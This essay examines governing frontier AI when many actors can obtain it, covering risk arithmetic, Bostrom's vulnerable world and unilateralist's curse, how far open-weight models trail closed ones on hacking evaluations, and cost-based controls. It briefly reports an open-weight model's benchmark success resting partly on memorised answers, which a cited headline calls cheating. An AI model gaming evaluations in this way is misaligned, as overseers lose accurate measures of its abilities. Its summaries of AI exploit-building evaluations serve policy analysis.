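# Governing frontier AI when many fast-moving actors can use it

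## Why the number of capable actors matters

Frontier AI governance is the body of laws, agreements and company practices that determine who may build and use the most advanced artificial intelligence, and on what terms. A *frontier model* is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability that exists at a given time. Few firms can afford to build one, so a government concerned only with the newest models has few firms to watch. Misuse is harder to watch because someone who wants to break into a hospital's network needs only a model good enough for the job, and such models become easier to obtain over time. A *capable actor* is a person, group, firm or state that could cause a given serious harm with the tools it can obtain. The number of such actors and the speed at which they can move strongly affect which rules can work.

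Developers train a model by running an enormous number of calculations on specialised chips. These gradually set the model's parameters, or weights, which are the numbers that determine its behaviour. Training is expensive but happens once. Running the finished model costs far less per task, though that cost recurs with every use. A *closed model* stays on the servers of its developer or a host, and users reach it through a service, so whoever runs the service can monitor them and cut them off. Anyone can download, run and modify the parameters of an *open-weight model* without paying for its training.

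*Distillation* is a cheaper way to build a good model. A developer trains its own model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. The new model gains some of the other model's ability without the developer having to repeat all the work that went into the original.

### How the number grows

The number of capable actors grows when a given capability becomes cheaper to obtain, and also when models improve enough that users need less skill. Either could happen without the other, and the evidence for each is of a different kind.

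*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) gives a simple model of how AI performance depends on cost. Performance is f_a(f_h(i)), where i is the money spent on training, f_h turns money into computing operations, and f_a turns operations into performance. Better chips raise f_h and better algorithms raise f_a, so each year a given level of performance costs less (the access effect) and a given budget buys more performance (the performance effect). Both terms come from *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (Tucker et al., 2020), which developed them for training data.

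The cost of reaching a given level of AI performance has fallen quickly. According to Pilz and colleagues, the computing power that a dollar buys doubled about every two years, while better algorithms halved the computation needed for 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test, every nine months. Together, these rates imply that the cost of that result would fall about 160-fold in four years. The actual cost fell slightly faster, from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021. An image classifier from 2017 can do little damage, but the cost of matching the language model GPT-3 followed a similar path. GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price.

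To show how a dangerous capability spreads as training gets cheaper, Pilz and colleagues imagine a large developer, a mid-sized company and an individual, each with a constant budget. The large developer reaches the capability first, the company can afford it some time later, and eventually the individual can too. By then the large developer has built something stronger, so new dangers keep appearing there first and then spreading to smaller actors. The paper acknowledges that the example's weakest point is its assumption that people can use only the models they train themselves. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the individual can use the model without waiting until they can afford to train one, and the developer cannot take the weights back.

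The evidence on skill comes mostly from computer security. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, studied 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. According to Help Net Security's *AI is helping low-skill hackers pull off advanced cyberattacks* (2026), actors the company rated medium or high risk made up 33% of the cases in the first half of the period and 56% in the second. Use of AI to find valid accounts inside an already breached network rose, while its use for phishing fell. The researchers note that work inside a breached network used to require technical knowledge. ITPro's *These sorts of post-compromise techniques used to be restricted to actors* reports that the least skilled actors in the same study used about 16 distinct techniques on average and the most skilled about 20.

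That is decent evidence that skill separates attackers less than it used to, but we can't infer much from it about how many attackers there are. The sample includes only people whom Anthropic caught and could assess in detail, and the share of high-risk cases might have risen partly because the company now catches different people.

Security vendors make stronger claims. *AI-Powered Script Kiddies Now Match State-Sponsored Hackers, Unit 42 Warns* (News Anyway, 2026) reports a test by Unit 42, the research team of the security firm Palo Alto Networks. The test found that AI could break in, raise its own access privileges and steal data within 10 hours, compared with about two weeks for a human testing team. Unit 42's head of threat intelligence expects people with a grudge against a former employer to become a real threat. Palo Alto Networks sells defences against such attacks, which gives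 it a commercial interest in the warning. Specialists also ran the test, so it measures how fast experts can work with AI and doesn't show how far a novice would get. Still, *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* (Townsend, 2026) reports a similar warning from Google's threat analysts about attackers with few resources.

Biology looks different so far. *Thoughts on Governing Catastrophic AI Misuse Risk*, a forum essay (Ben_N, 2026), cites a recent randomised laboratory trial in which AI seemed to help with particular tasks but had no significant effect on whether people completed the core tasks from start to finish.

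### The arithmetic

Suppose N actors could each cause a catastrophe, and each has the same independent chance p of doing so in a given year. One actor refrains with probability 1 − p. All of them refrain with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance of at least one catastrophe in the year is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^N.

Take p = 0.1%, a figure chosen only for illustration.

| Capable actors | Chance of at least one catastrophe in a year | Chance over ten years | Yearly chance per actor that would hold the yearly total at 1% |
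|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 9.5% | 1 in 1,000 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 63% | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 63% | over 99.99% | 1 in 100,000 |

The last column matters most for policy. When the total risk is small, it roughly equals the number of actors, N, times the probability that each does harm, p. Keeping that risk constant as the number of actors rises tenfold therefore requires each actor to become ten times less likely to do harm. A screening system that was adequate for 10 laboratories has to be a hundred times better for 1,000.

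Sotos (2017) used the same formula in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* to estimate how long a civilisation lasts once many of its members can end it. The median survival time is about 0.7/(Np) years, where N is the number of capable actors and p is the chance that each one ends the civilisation in a given year. With 1,000 actors at 0.1% each, that is about eight months. To estimate N, Sotos counted the people who had published scientific articles on genetic techniques over eight years and found almost 180,000 with five or more. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) assumes each of 180,000 people has a one-in-a-million yearly chance of creating a civilisation-ending plague and gets a median of 3.8 years. If the work needs an organisation's money as well as one person's knowledge, and only 2,755 entities qualify, the median becomes 251 years.

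The gap between 3.8 and 251 years comes entirely from a judgement about who counts as capable. Nobody has measured p, so the formula is useful for showing how risk responds to N but is a poor forecast.

### How far the assumptions hold

Very few people want to kill large numbers of strangers, which the formula can represent with a low p. Such an attack requires someone who is both willing and able. Suppose one person in a million would do it if they had the means. A random group of 1,000 capable people would then have a 0.1% chance of including at least one such person, while a group of a million would have a 63% chance.

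Capable people are a selected group, though, and this has probably protected everyone. Training in virology takes years of patient work, which most would-be mass murderers do not put in. In an essay quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, worries that disturbed and unskilled people, who make up most individual bad actors, might gain the most from AI that makes killing easier. If he is right, newcomers to the pool would be more dangerous on average than the people already in it, and p would rise along with N. Ben_N, by contrast, thinks the near-term danger lies with state programmes, small motivated teams with laboratory access, and compromised insiders, and doubts that current models could turn a random person into a threat of that size. Based on the biological evidence so far, Ben_N's view seems the better guess, but only about current models.

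Deterrence makes actors less likely to misuse AI if they fear getting caught. It works on criminals who want to enjoy their profits and on states that fear retaliation against their cities. It does little against someone willing to die, and it depends on identifying the culprit, which Unit 42 expects AI to make harder.

Actors' chances of success are plainly not independent. Suppose a new method of attack has an even chance of working. If it works, each actor has a 0.2% yearly chance of causing a catastrophe, and if it doesn't, nobody succeeds. The average chance per actor is still 0.1%. With 1,000 actors, the chance of at least one catastrophe in the first year is about 43%, compared with 63% if the actors were independent. The expected number of catastrophes is the same, but they all occur in the case where the method works. Imitation also clusters catastrophes, since other actors can copy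 a successful attack. Correlation therefore makes quiet years more common and bad years worse, so a run of quiet years is less reassuring than it looks.

The number of defenders grows too, which is the most serious challenge to the bare arithmetic. Sotos accounts for existing defences in the definition of N by excluding actors whose attacks would fail against them. Cheap AI that finds flaws in software helps the people who repair it, but it also helps attackers, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out. The report cites one study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage in biology. The reason Pilz and colleagues give is that even a very good protein-prediction model may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent that somebody designed with a weaker one.

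Defence also has to reach the people who need it. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) observes that theoretical results about the balance between offence and defence assume that organisations invest in defence. Leading technology companies do, but the paper warns that "trailing-edge" organisations may not. Sotos makes the equivalent point about medicine, where a vaccine that exists only on paper protects nobody.

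### The vulnerable world hypothesis

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers an extreme version of the many-actors problem. The physicist Leo Szilard conceived of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. Bostrom considers it lucky that a bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. He asks what would have happened if it had needed only an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass.

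In Bostrom's "easy nukes" world, Szilard cannot keep the secret, because other physicists will find it and he cannot persuade them to stay silent without telling them why. A government could close the physics departments, but the dismissed physicists would wonder what the danger was, and some would work it out. Confiscating glass, metal and batteries would come too late and miss too much of the supply. Hundreds of people, with no need to coordinate, would each destroy a city out of hatred, for ransom or out of curiosity.

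Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that, if technological development continues, it will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". Devastation means the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global output that lasts over a decade. The default condition is roughly the present one. States cannot reliably stop individuals from preparing illegal acts, no mechanism reliably solves global coordination problems, and motives vary so widely that some people, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if it greatly harmed them too. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

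A more destructive technology can threaten civilisation even if it is harder to use. Civilisation might well survive if five semi-skilled people could build one small nuclear bomb in a year. It probably would not if the same group could release a pathogen that kills billions in that time, because only one group has to succeed. Bostrom also describes vulnerabilities that arise from incentives, such as weapons that reward whichever state strikes first, and these require only a handful of actors.

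Changing people's motives would not help much. Bostrom estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual would cut this kind of risk by perhaps 5% or 10%. In the N-actor formula, halving p roughly halves the risk when the risk is small, but has much less effect when N times p is large. If ten attacks are expected each year, for example, halving that number still leaves a better than 99% chance of at least one.

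Bostrom's remaining option is to combine preventive policing that can intercept almost anyone with global governance that can bind every state, since a single state that declined to police its citizens would leave a gap in this protection. The paper illustrates such policing with a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everybody wears a tag with cameras and microphones, software analyzes the feed, and officers intervene. It would cost about $140 per person per year, or less than 1% of world output.

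An obvious objection is that this would itself be a catastrophe, and Bostrom lists many of the dangers. Such a system could protect despots from rebellion and let an intolerant majority interfere in every part of life. A captured world government might never allow the experiments that would show a better way. Bostrom does not say whether the benefits outweigh these dangers. Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, adds the practical objection that a regime trying to keep a capability away from everyone as it gets cheaper must become more invasive and less effective, because the number of people to track grows rapidly. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* points out that even nuclear control took decades of diplomacy and some military confrontation, and was enforceable only because weapons depend on enriched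 uranium, a physical bottleneck.

Universal surveillance lowers the risk from many weak actors by creating one very strong actor, and the formula must then include that actor's chance of doing terrible harm. This could make sense in a world of easy nukes, but it seems hard to justify while dangerous acts still depend on inputs that someone can monitor. Bostrom's nearer-term suggestions are much milder, such as background checks in certain laboratories and DNA synthesis through a small number of closely monitored providers.

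### The unilateralist's curse

Having many capable actors can also cause harm even when they all mean well, if each can act alone. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) consider agents who all want the common good and must each decide whether to take a step that affects everyone, such as publishing a dangerous discovery. Each agent estimates the value of the step with some random error and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. Because one agent is enough to make the step happen, whether it happens depends on the most optimistic estimate. The more agents there are, the further that estimate tends to be above the true value.

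The effect is large even in small groups. If the true value is −1, so that the step is a mistake, and errors are normally distributed with standard deviation 1, a single agent errs about 16% of the time. The chance that at least one agent acts is about 50% with four agents and 82% with ten. These figures come from the N-actor formula, with p now the probability of an honest misjudgement. The effect resembles the winner's curse at auctions, where the winner may have paid too much because every other bidder thought the item worth less (Armstrong 2016, *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*).

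One of the paper's historical cases concerns the hydrogen bomb. In the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew the mechanism, and each had decided to keep it secret. Then staff at the *Progressive*, an American magazine, worked it out and published it because they believed secrecy was feeding the Cold War. A developer deciding whether to publish model weights is in a similar position. If ten developers hold comparable models and nine judge release too dangerous, the tenth can still release its model, and the release is permanent. Developers also have commercial reasons to go first. The course provider AI Safety Fundamentals notes that they would collect the benefits of early deployment while bearing only a small fraction of the added global risk.

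Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which an agent who could act alone should become less willing to do so, by enough to cancel the bias. Agents might pool their evidence, or hold a vote and abide by it. An agent who can do neither should estimate the value of the action assuming that everyone else has judged it harmful. In one version of the model, the estimated value needed to justify acting rises from 0.54 with two agents to 1 with four. Laws can also correct the bias, but only within a country. When countries' laws differ, the outcome depends on the most permissive government, much as it would otherwise depend on the most optimistic scientist.

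*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues that history counts against the principle, because much progress came from mavericks whom their contemporaries would have outvoted. Bostrom and colleagues concede this, and discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War when most colleagues with the same access presumably would not have. They answer that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past societies may have been so deferential that a bias towards independent action helped them. Neither answer settles the historical question. The case for conformity is strongest where nobody can undo a mistake, and an open-weight release is harder to undo than most of the maverick actions that turned out well.

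### Agility

Whether an institution can cope depends on the actors' *agility* as well as their number. Agility is how quickly an actor can obtain, adapt and use a capability relative to how quickly the institution can notice and respond. The same criminal group may therefore be slow relative to a bank's security team but fast relative to a legislature.

In computer security, *The terrifying rise of AI hacking tools* (Sabin, 2026) describes widely available tools that breach corporate networks within hours and overwhelm the defenders. An attack with a pathogen needs materials and laboratory work, which gives others more time to notice, but the response is also slower. According to Sotos, after a release somebody must detect the outbreak, identify the agent, and then develop, test, manufacture and distribute a remedy, perhaps in billions of doses, before the disease takes hold. Ben_N concludes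 that detection helps only if enforcement can step in before the harm is done. There is time for that when a process takes weeks and uses visible inputs, but there may be none when it is fast and needs only ordinary resources.

Having more actors also slows the institution down. If one team needs a week to investigate a suspect, ten suspects take it ten weeks and a thousand take it about nineteen years. More staff or better software can shorten the queue, but the institution's capacity has to grow as fast as the number of actors to keep up.

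Bostrom warns that a dangerous discovery might leave only hours or days to react, while a working surveillance system would take years to build and international agreements can stall for decades. There is usually more time to react with frontier AI, because a capability tends to appear in a closed model some months before people can download a model that can do the same. Toner calls this interval an adaptation buffer. If a rule takes longer than the buffer to write and enforce, the capability will already have spread, and the rule will have to cover many more people.

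## How far open-weight models trail the frontier

The length of an adaptation buffer depends largely on the *lag* of open-weight models behind closed frontier ones. To measure this lag, researchers test an open-weight model, find the earliest closed model that scored as well, and count the months between the two release dates. The result varies so much with the test that a government planning around the wrong figure could be off by several months.

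### The AISI study

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published its first measurement of the lag, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* AISI picked two models that, at release, seemed likely to lead open-weight models in hacking. They were GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Z.ai (also called Zhipu), and V4-Pro, from its rival DeepSeek.

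Part of the test was a set of 70 narrow tasks, each requiring a particular skill such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a cipher. A technical person with little security experience could do 18 of them, and eight usually required an expert with over ten years of security experience. Each model had five attempts at each task and could use up to 2.5 million tokens (the small units of text that models process) per attempt. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well at all four levels of difficulty as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, released four months earlier. V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older. AISI's internal tests had found lags of 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025.

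The other part, "The Last Ones", simulated an attack on a company's network. A model starts with access to one point in a network of about 20 machines and must work through 32 steps on its own. AISI estimates that this would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model made ten runs of up to 100 million tokens, and AISI averaged the number of steps completed. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older.

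AISI therefore puts the lag at 4 to 7 months. That range fits GLM-5.2 better than V4-Pro. V4-Pro got less far through the network than Sonnet 4.5, a closed model that was seven months older and was not at the frontier even when it came out.

The open-weight models were cheaper. At the developers' advertised prices, a full run on the network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro, though V4-Pro achieved less per run. On tasks that both models in a pair always solved, AISI found that GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task against $15.17 for Opus 4.6, and V4-Pro cost $0.28 against $12.50 for Opus 4.5.

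The longer lag on the long task suggests that open-weight models lack something that mainly long tasks require, perhaps the ability to keep to a plan for hours or to recover from an earlier mistake. Compounding errors widen the difference in scores but don't lengthen the lag. A model that gets each of 32 steps right 99% of the time would finish about 72% of its runs, while one that gets each step right 97% of the time would finish only 38%. But if GLM-5.2 were as reliable as Opus 4.6 at every step, it would match Opus 4.6 on long tasks too.

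AISI reasonably treats this evidence as weaker than the evidence from the narrow tasks. It has only a few simulated networks, so one difficult step can shift the estimate a lot. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, but the step count doesn't show whether it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or had lost track of what it was doing. AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so the true lag may be slightly shorter on both kinds of test.

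### Kimi K3

Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and promised to publish its weights by 27 July. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), jointly tested the model before the weights were due. According to UK AISI / CAISI (2026), K3 did better than GLM-5.2 but far worse than the leading American models.

They used ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. For each flaw, a model has to write an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to attack, and it earns partial credit for intermediate stages. K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%, while the leading American models averaged 76%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. K3 never reached the last stage, at which an attacker can run any code on the target, while the leading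 models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

On "The Last Ones", K3 averaged 17 of the 32 steps, against 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading models. It completed all 32 in one of ten runs, whereas the two best closed models did so in six and seven. One success in ten could still be useful to a patient attacker. If that were K3's true rate, 22 independent attempts would give a 90% chance of at least one success. But ten runs are too few to establish the rate, and failed attempts on a real network might alert defenders. The simulation has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

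For this comparison, the testers switched off the American models' usual safeguards. That is the right way to compare maximum ability, but it overstates the gap a criminal would face, because the public versions of those models block much of this work, while K3's safeguards blocked none of it.

### Later estimates

Z.ai unveiled GLM-5.3 in August, and three groups have since published tests of its hacking ability that imply different lags. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives the October estimate from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Epoch AI based the estimate on its own index of about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test how well a model builds exploits.

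Anthropic's own tests suggest a shorter lag, of about four months. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reports that GLM-5.3 produced complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced in April and given only to selected defenders, did so in 56 of 410. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has argued for caution about open weights, so it has an interest in this finding.

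When the security firm Irregular ran GLM-5.3 through 13 multistage attack scenarios, the model completed three at least once. This was the best result Irregular had seen from an open-weight model, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). The firm had seen a similar progression in closed models, beginning with GPT-5.2 in December 2025, which suggests a lag of up to eight months. The lag seems to be longer for longer tasks, as in AISI's study.

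Estimates of the lag in general ability tend to be shorter. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months between January and May 2026. Mozilla, which advocates open models, estimated 4.4 months from data on the length of tasks that models can complete, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Mozilla also calculated that this length doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both rates continued, open models would overtake closed ones in about 11 months, which seems unlikely and is a reason not to rely on the fitted trends.

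The most recent estimate of the lag, made by the research engineer Sebastian Raschka in December 2026, is about three months. Head Topics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？* explains how he obtained it. Raschka scores every model on one fixed version of an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, because the firm's main index changes too often for comparisons over time. When Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to K3, the model matched a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. K3.1 Pro was still the best open-weight model on 3 December, by which time the lag had grown to 93 days. The lag grows daily until someone releases a better open-weight model.

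### Why the figures differ

Much of the disagreement remains even when the estimates cover the same model. yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* compares models by their scores on Artificial Analysis's main index, while CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) uses CAISI's own tests. Together with AISI's results, these sources give four comparisons for GLM-5.2.

| Test of GLM-5.2 | Closed model with a similar result | Lag |
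|---|---|---|
| General index (yaroslavvb) | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| Narrow hacking tasks (AISI) | Opus 4.6 | about 4 months |
| Overall ability (CAISI) | GPT-5.2 | about 6 months |
| Simulated network attack (AISI) | Opus 4.5 | just under 7 months |

Even the two general measures differ by almost three months. One reason may be that some tests are public. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found that open models were roughly 8 to 10 months behind on those with private questions, but only 4 to 6 months behind on public ones. Developers can tune a model to a public test, deliberately or not, and the answers can end up in its training data. Irregular found a similar problem when it planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In about 80% of the successful runs it examined, memorised code contributed to the answer. Help Net Security adds that closed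 models also do this, so memorisation can distort the measured lag in either direction.

The measured lag also depends on the choice of closed models. Raschka counts only those that the general public can use. If a capability first appeared in a restricted model such as Mythos Preview, he measures from its later public release, so his lag is shorter than it would be if he counted from the restricted one.

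The size of the lag may also depend on the computing budget. Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, estimated that open models trailed the frontier by 5.7 months in the length of hacking task they could complete. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that this length had been doubling every 5.7 months since 2024, so a typical open model could handle tasks about half as long as a frontier model could. But when Lyptus let GPT-5.3-Codex use ten million tokens instead of two million, the length rose from 3.1 hours of expert work to 10.5, equivalent to about ten months of progress at the same doubling rate. An attacker with a cheap open model and a large budget could perhaps make up the whole lag if open models benefit as much from extra tokens, though GLM-5.2's stall at step 11 is a reason to doubt that they do.

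The average of these figures, roughly five months, would not be the lag for any particular danger. A hospital that must repair its software before criminals can exploit the flaws needs to know the lag for building exploits. Epoch AI's estimate that open models trail by about seven months at assembling IKEA furniture doesn't help the hospital. Criminals can also choose the best open-weight model for their task, so the lag that matters is that model's.

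An open-weight model can also trail the frontier by only a few months and still be far less capable, if the frontier has just jumped. By Raschka's measure, K3 was 95 days behind when it came out, but the best closed models could complete exploits that K3 could not.

### What shortens the lag

Cheaper computation and better algorithms lower the cost of catching up, as Pilz and colleagues' model predicts, and GLM-5.3 is a recent example. Two months after releasing GLM-5.2, Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same 700-billion-parameter base model. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports the company's statement that all the improvement came from further training, mainly reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and developers reward success. If that is right, a developer that already has a good model can give it a dangerous skill without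 paying to train a new base model.

Chinese developers design models to run efficiently, partly because American export rules have made it hard for them to buy the best processors. Hindustan Times' *America’s AI labs are under threat from cheap Chinese rivals* gives the example of "mixture of experts" models, which activate only the parts that a query needs. In July 2026, the average cost per task in Artificial Analysis's tests was $0.04 for DeepSeek's most capable model, $0.95 for K3 and $2.75 for Anthropic's Fable.

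Epoch AI, in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026), estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. Some scores have become cheaper much faster than that. The cost of answering a PhD-level science test with 75% accuracy fell about 750-fold in less than 18 months, from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents. Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle* reports a slower decline, citing Mozilla's figure that the price of GPT-4-level output fell from $20 to $0.40 per million tokens in three years, or a little under fourfold a year. That figure is a price per token, so it leaves out any saving from models that need fewer tokens for the same task.

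If prices fall 13-fold a year, the price of a given capability drops by more than half in four months. AISI's comparison of GLM-5.2 with Opus 4.6 fits that rate well, while V4-Pro was far cheaper than the rate would predict. So a capability usually becomes cheaper at about the time it reaches an open-weight model. Low running costs also help developers catch up, because reinforcement learning requires running a model through a great many practice tasks.

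Distillation is the most disputed cause. In July 2026 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of training K3 on the best outputs of Anthropic's Fable. @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に* reports that the White House also raised the possibility of sanctions and a ban on American companies using Chinese models. On 8 September three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026).

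*China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (Reuters, 2026) reports that Chinese officials defended distillation in July talks with the Americans, calling it a standard technique. Distillation is common, and no law forbids it as such, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict its use to build competing models in their terms of service. @IT explains that developers rely on those terms rather than on copyright because the law on models is unsettled.

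American companies could lengthen the lag by blocking distillation, but only if it is a main cause of the narrowing gap. An unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main cause, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several. The Decoder sees some support for the distillation accusation in K3's uneven results. Anthropic's filters block requests for advanced hacking help, so a model trained on Claude's answers would get few examples of it and might end up strong in general but weak at exploits, as K3 was.

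The same reasoning does not fit Z.ai's models well. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was closer to the frontier in hacking than in overall ability. GLM-5.3 then came close to Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, even though Z.ai presumably could not collect that model's outputs in bulk because Anthropic had restricted access to it. Distillation may well have helped Chinese developers improve their models' general skills, but a developer can apparently catch up in hacking without copying the leading model's answers.

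### Users, defended targets and the next jump

None of these measurements shows how many people use the models. Anyone may download K3, but the file takes up about 1.56 terabytes and Mozilla recommends at least 64 specialised chips, so most people who hold the weights cannot run the model themselves. They can pay a company to host it, but the host could then watch what they do. Anyone who wants to run a comparable model unobserved on a home computer has to wait longer. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a finding from August 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware match the frontier within a year. Use is growing, and Hindustan Times reports that token consumption of the top Chinese developers' models tripled between May and June 2026 on OpenRouter, a marketplace for models. That doesn't show how many people use them, because one busy company can use more tokens than thousands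 of individuals.

Success against a real, defended target is a separate matter. In November 2026 the testing company Vals tested models on two simulated corporate networks. A DeepSeek model completed 73% of the tasks on average, and OpenAI's most advanced hacking model, which only trusted partners can use, completed 81%. The Geek's *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей* puts the cost of an attack at $2 to $3 with DeepSeek and $17 to $46 with a closed OpenAI model. These figures suggest that the lag of open-weight models now matters very little.

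The security company Hacktron got a very different result from a more realistic test. It gave five models a working exploit for a serious flaw in PHP, a language that runs much of the web, and asked them to adapt it to a server configured like a real one. Hacktron's *php2shell* reports that both closed models succeeded within about six hours and that all three open-weight models had failed after more than 18. Hacktron also saw no convincing public evidence that criminals were exploiting the flaw on a large scale, and suggests that the weakness of open models may be part of the reason. Hacktron tested only one task, so its result is limited evidence. Epoch AI found that, in another test with real software, GLM-5.3 turned Firefox security fixes that users had not yet received into working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The ability to attack real products has clearly spread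 to some extent, but it depends heavily on the target.

Past lags are also a poor guide to how fast others will copy the next advance. AISI said so in July, because Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had just produced some of the largest jumps it had seen and no open-weight model had yet matched them. That month Drew Dennison, co-founder of the security firm Semgrep, told SC Media in *More Mythos-like models are coming* that no open-weight model was close to Mythos at generating exploits. Z.ai unveiled GLM-5.3 a few weeks later. By the end of September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) had written for Anthropic in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that models comparable to Mythos Preview had arrived.

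The next jump could take less time to copy, or it could take longer, particularly if it depends on a much larger base model. On the general index that yaroslavvb uses, the lag has ranged from 2.2 to 9.8 months. Even a 9.8-month lag would end before a law that takes a year to pass came into force.

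## How controls weaken as costs fall

When a capability spreads faster than a legislature can act, a government may try to slow the spread by making the capability more expensive to get. It could restrict sales of AI chips or require cloud companies to check who rents them. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026), which the research organisation RAND published in August, models how long such measures can stay effective. Its most important result is that controls on a dangerous capability can weaken without any change in policy.

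### RAND's framework

Each actor in the model compares the value of an AI capability with the cost of acquiring it. That cost tends to fall once a developer has demonstrated the capability at the frontier. A gang that expects to extort $200,000 with a hacking tool would not pay $2 million for it, but would pay $20,000. As the cost falls, more actors have a reason to acquire the capability, even if nothing else about them changes.

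A counterproliferation regime is the set of laws and agencies meant to keep a capability away from untrustworthy actors. It will allow some access, perhaps by security firms or hospitals, but demand can grow well beyond that. Officials then have to watch, refuse or stop everyone who wants the capability and isn't supposed to have it. This work grows with the number of such actors and may eventually exceed what the regime can sustain.

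In Sytsma's account, a regime fails only if three conditions hold at once. Policy can influence two of them, so a government may be able to prevent failure without removing every cause. Raising the cost of acquisition gives governments a limited period to act, which they can extend by investing in kinds of enforcement whose costs grow slowly as the number of actors rises. Sytsma would use the time to build defences and to guard the inputs that a particular attack needs, such as synthetic DNA for a pathogen, because those inputs may stay scarce after the models become widely available.

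Higher costs deter only actors who would have paid the original price but can't or won't pay the new one, such as the gang. A state that values a capability at billions of dollars will still pay nine times as much, and a teenager with $50 couldn't have afforded it anyway. The control therefore does little about state programmes, which Ben_N considers among the main near-term biological dangers.

### How much time a control buys

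A short calculation, which is an illustration and not part of RAND's model, shows how much the answer depends on the speed at which costs fall. Suppose a capability costs C today and the cost falls r-fold each year, so that after t years it is C/r^t. An actor who can pay V has to wait until C/r^t equals V, which takes ln(C/V) / ln r years, where ln is the natural logarithm. If a control multiplies the cost by k, the wait becomes ln(kC/V) / ln r years. The control has therefore bought

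ln k / ln r years.

The delay does not depend on C or V, so it is the same for an actor who would have waited one year as for one who would have waited five. An actor who can already afford the higher price is not delayed.

The value of r depends on which cost matters. According to Pilz and colleagues' figures, the cost of training GPT-3 fell to a tenth in two years, which implies an r of about 3. Epoch AI's estimate for the cost of reaching a given benchmark score gives an r of 13.

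| Increase in cost (k) | Time bought at r = 3 | Time bought at r = 13 |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 8 months | 3 months |
| 9-fold | 2 years | 10 months |
| 100-fold | 4.2 years | 1.8 years |
| 1,000-fold | 6.3 years | 2.7 years |

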